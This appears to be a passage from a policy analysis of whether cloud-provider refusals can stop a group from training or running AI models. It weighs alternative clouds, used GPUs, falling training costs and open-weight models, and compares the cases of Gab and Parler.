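The cheapest and most useful preparation is to store a few checkpoints with another company, which costs very little. Renting hall space for 64 servers costs almost $1 million a year at the CBRE rate. Few firms would pay that for a cluster that sat idle in case of a dispute, so the cluster has to justify its cost by running experiments, inference or smaller runs.

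In the forum post *Google killed my $1M ARR startup overnight*, a start-up founder writing as vadumo said someone had stolen a key to the company's account and run up $4,200 in charges for AI services. Google then suspended the project where the company kept everything, the founder said, including the product's software and more than a million customer photos. Nobody has confirmed this story, and the company wasn't training models, but a developer with all its checkpoints in one cloud could lose access to them in the same way.

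### Whether other clouds are the easier way out

The resale market adds little for a firm that one cloud provider has suspended, because the firm has plenty of other providers to ask and can switch easily. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs and rated 84 of them. Signing up with one of them takes days or weeks and doesn't require an engineer to repair servers.

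The refused group could also try other clouds, but refusals are correlated. Companies that check customers against the same official list will turn away the same names, and a legal ban applies to all the providers in a country. If refusals were independent, and each of the 84 rated providers had a 95% chance of refusing the group, the chance that all of them refused would be only about 1%.

When a company refuses a customer on its own judgement, other providers may never hear of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that clouds would need to share information, because a customer could otherwise divide its work among several of them. Heim and colleagues think that hiding a frontier training run this way would be very difficult, because it would take more than ten providers. A customer training at 10²⁴ FLOP would not need to divide the work, because many individual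 providers have the 370 H100s needed.

As long as cloud providers don't tell each other which customers they have refused, other clouds are a larger gap in enforcement than used chips. A government that wants refusals to work should probably close that gap first. If it succeeds, the second-hand market will matter more, because it will be one of the few options the refused group has left. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a related argument by a researcher named Gomes, who thinks restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

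### Tight markets, gluts and cheaper training

A cutoff is most effective when computing power is scarce. Cloud companies with more demand than chips lose nothing by turning away a doubtful customer, and owners keep their old chips in service instead of selling them. In a glut, providers with idle machines have a reason to vet customers less carefully, and more used chips come up for sale at lower prices. A policy that worked in early 2026 could therefore weaken within a year even if the rules don't change.

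The market was tight for most of 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents had risen 9% for the A100 and 54% for the H100 since January, though Asianet Newsable gave 35% for the H100 from the same data. Even the 32-gigabyte V100 had started to sell at a premium of about $200, because it can still run some medium-sized models.

In late November there were signs of a glut, such as the unsold servers that The Information described, but mainly in the newest chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that H100 and H200 rents also rose in the week to 28 November. Cutoffs were therefore probably still almost as effective as before, at least against customers who wanted Hopper chips.

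Better training methods help the buyer whatever happens to prices. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about two years. At 6x a year, the same reduction will take about 15 months. The refused group cannot realistically complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now, but by the end of 2028 it might get the same capability from 510 A100s. A refusal that prevents a particular capability today therefore delays it by a few years at most, unless the authorities also find a way to control smaller clusters. The delay may still be worth having if others use the time to prepare defences.

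### Using a downloaded model

A group that only wants to use a model may not need a training run. *Beyond Training* summarises an argument by a researcher named Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make cloud-based controls partly obsolete, because people can run the models in many places besides a few large providers.

The $22,000 V100 machine that Cao and colleagues built supports this. It could generate about 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each a day at the speed they report for conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. Even in its most expensive workload, hardware and electricity would cost about 36 cents per million tokens over three years, while the AI company Together AI charged 88 cents for a model of the same size. The group would also need staff and a room, but not permission from any cloud or model company.

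Larger models might fit too. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters take up 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the 128 V100s have 2,048 gigabytes of memory between them. But Cao and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. These models need work to be divided differently between chips, and an old cluster could be very slow with them.

A cloud refusal therefore does little to prevent the misuse of models that anyone can download. Cloud companies may not notice such misuse on their own machines because, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, it probably would not use enough compute to stand out from ordinary inference. A refusal is more useful for preventing someone from training a new model or adding capabilities that the developers of open-weight models left out. Even then, it is less effective against fine-tuning,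 which often takes less compute than the smallest target run.

### What happened to Gab and Parler

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer that lost access to a cloud and then trained a model on its own hardware. This may be because such refusals are rare, other clouds accept the refused customers, or the people involved don't talk about it. The closest comparisons are two social networks that lost their web hosting.

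The social network Gab lost its hosting company in 2018, after a man who had used the network killed 11 people in a Pittsburgh synagogue. *Gab, Social Network and Lightning Rod for Controversy, Is Back Online* (Morris, 2018) reported its return on 5 November, nine days after the attack. Gab later built its own hosting infrastructure. According to The Independent, Gab said more than 25 service providers, app stores and payment companies had banned it.

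Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, and Parler returned about five weeks later with a different host, SkySilk. The Independent contrasts Parler, which was crippled by the loss of services, with Gab, which stayed online. In *Parler's epic fail*, the software developer Alex Gleason used the case to argue that organisations should run their own servers, and offered a guide to doing so on a small budget.

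Gab's experience suggests that owning machines protects an organisation best if it has them before the next refusal, while Parler's suggests that switching to another provider may be quicker than building a data center. But both companies were hosting websites, which is much easier than training a model. Websites run on ordinary servers, which are cheap and widely available, and a small site can restart on a few. A training cluster needs hundreds of scarce chips with fast links between them. However, a social network loses users every day it is offline, while a developer can wait several months for a cluster if nobody else is about to release a better model.

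### What owned compute is worth to a lawful firm

Suppliers of AI models have also cut off lawful firms for commercial reasons. OmbuLabs, a software consultancy, reports that Anthropic withdrew nearly all access from the coding company Windsurf in June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy it. In 2026 OpenAI announced it would end access for Cursor, another coding company, after SpaceX bought it. OmbuLabs expects Cursor to be fine because most of its users had already moved to models from Anthropic or Google.

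Both companies lost access to models, so owning chips would have helped only if an open-weight model could have done the same work. But their cases show that a lawful customer can lose an important supplier because of a dispute or a takeover. A company that rents GPUs could face the same problem if its provider is also a competitor.

Protection against a cutoff is rarely enough to justify buying a cluster. If a firm has a 2% chance each year of a cutoff that would cost it $2 million, the expected loss is $40,000 a year, far less than the rent for a hall with 64 servers. The protection is worth more as an extra benefit of a cluster that already pays for itself, or to a firm whose whole business depends on one model. A firm that owns machines can also bargain harder with cloud companies because it can turn down a bad contract.

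Heim and colleagues recognise that stricter duties for clouds could harm small customers, and they warn that the cost of compliance could concentrate power among the hyperscalers. They suggest that any scheme for cutting off developers should include a way to appeal. A quick appeal would help a suspended firm much more than used chips would, because the firm could resume its training run within days. Without quick appeals, stricter cloud rules would give lawful firms a reason to buy their own machines, and regulators would then see less of what those firms do.
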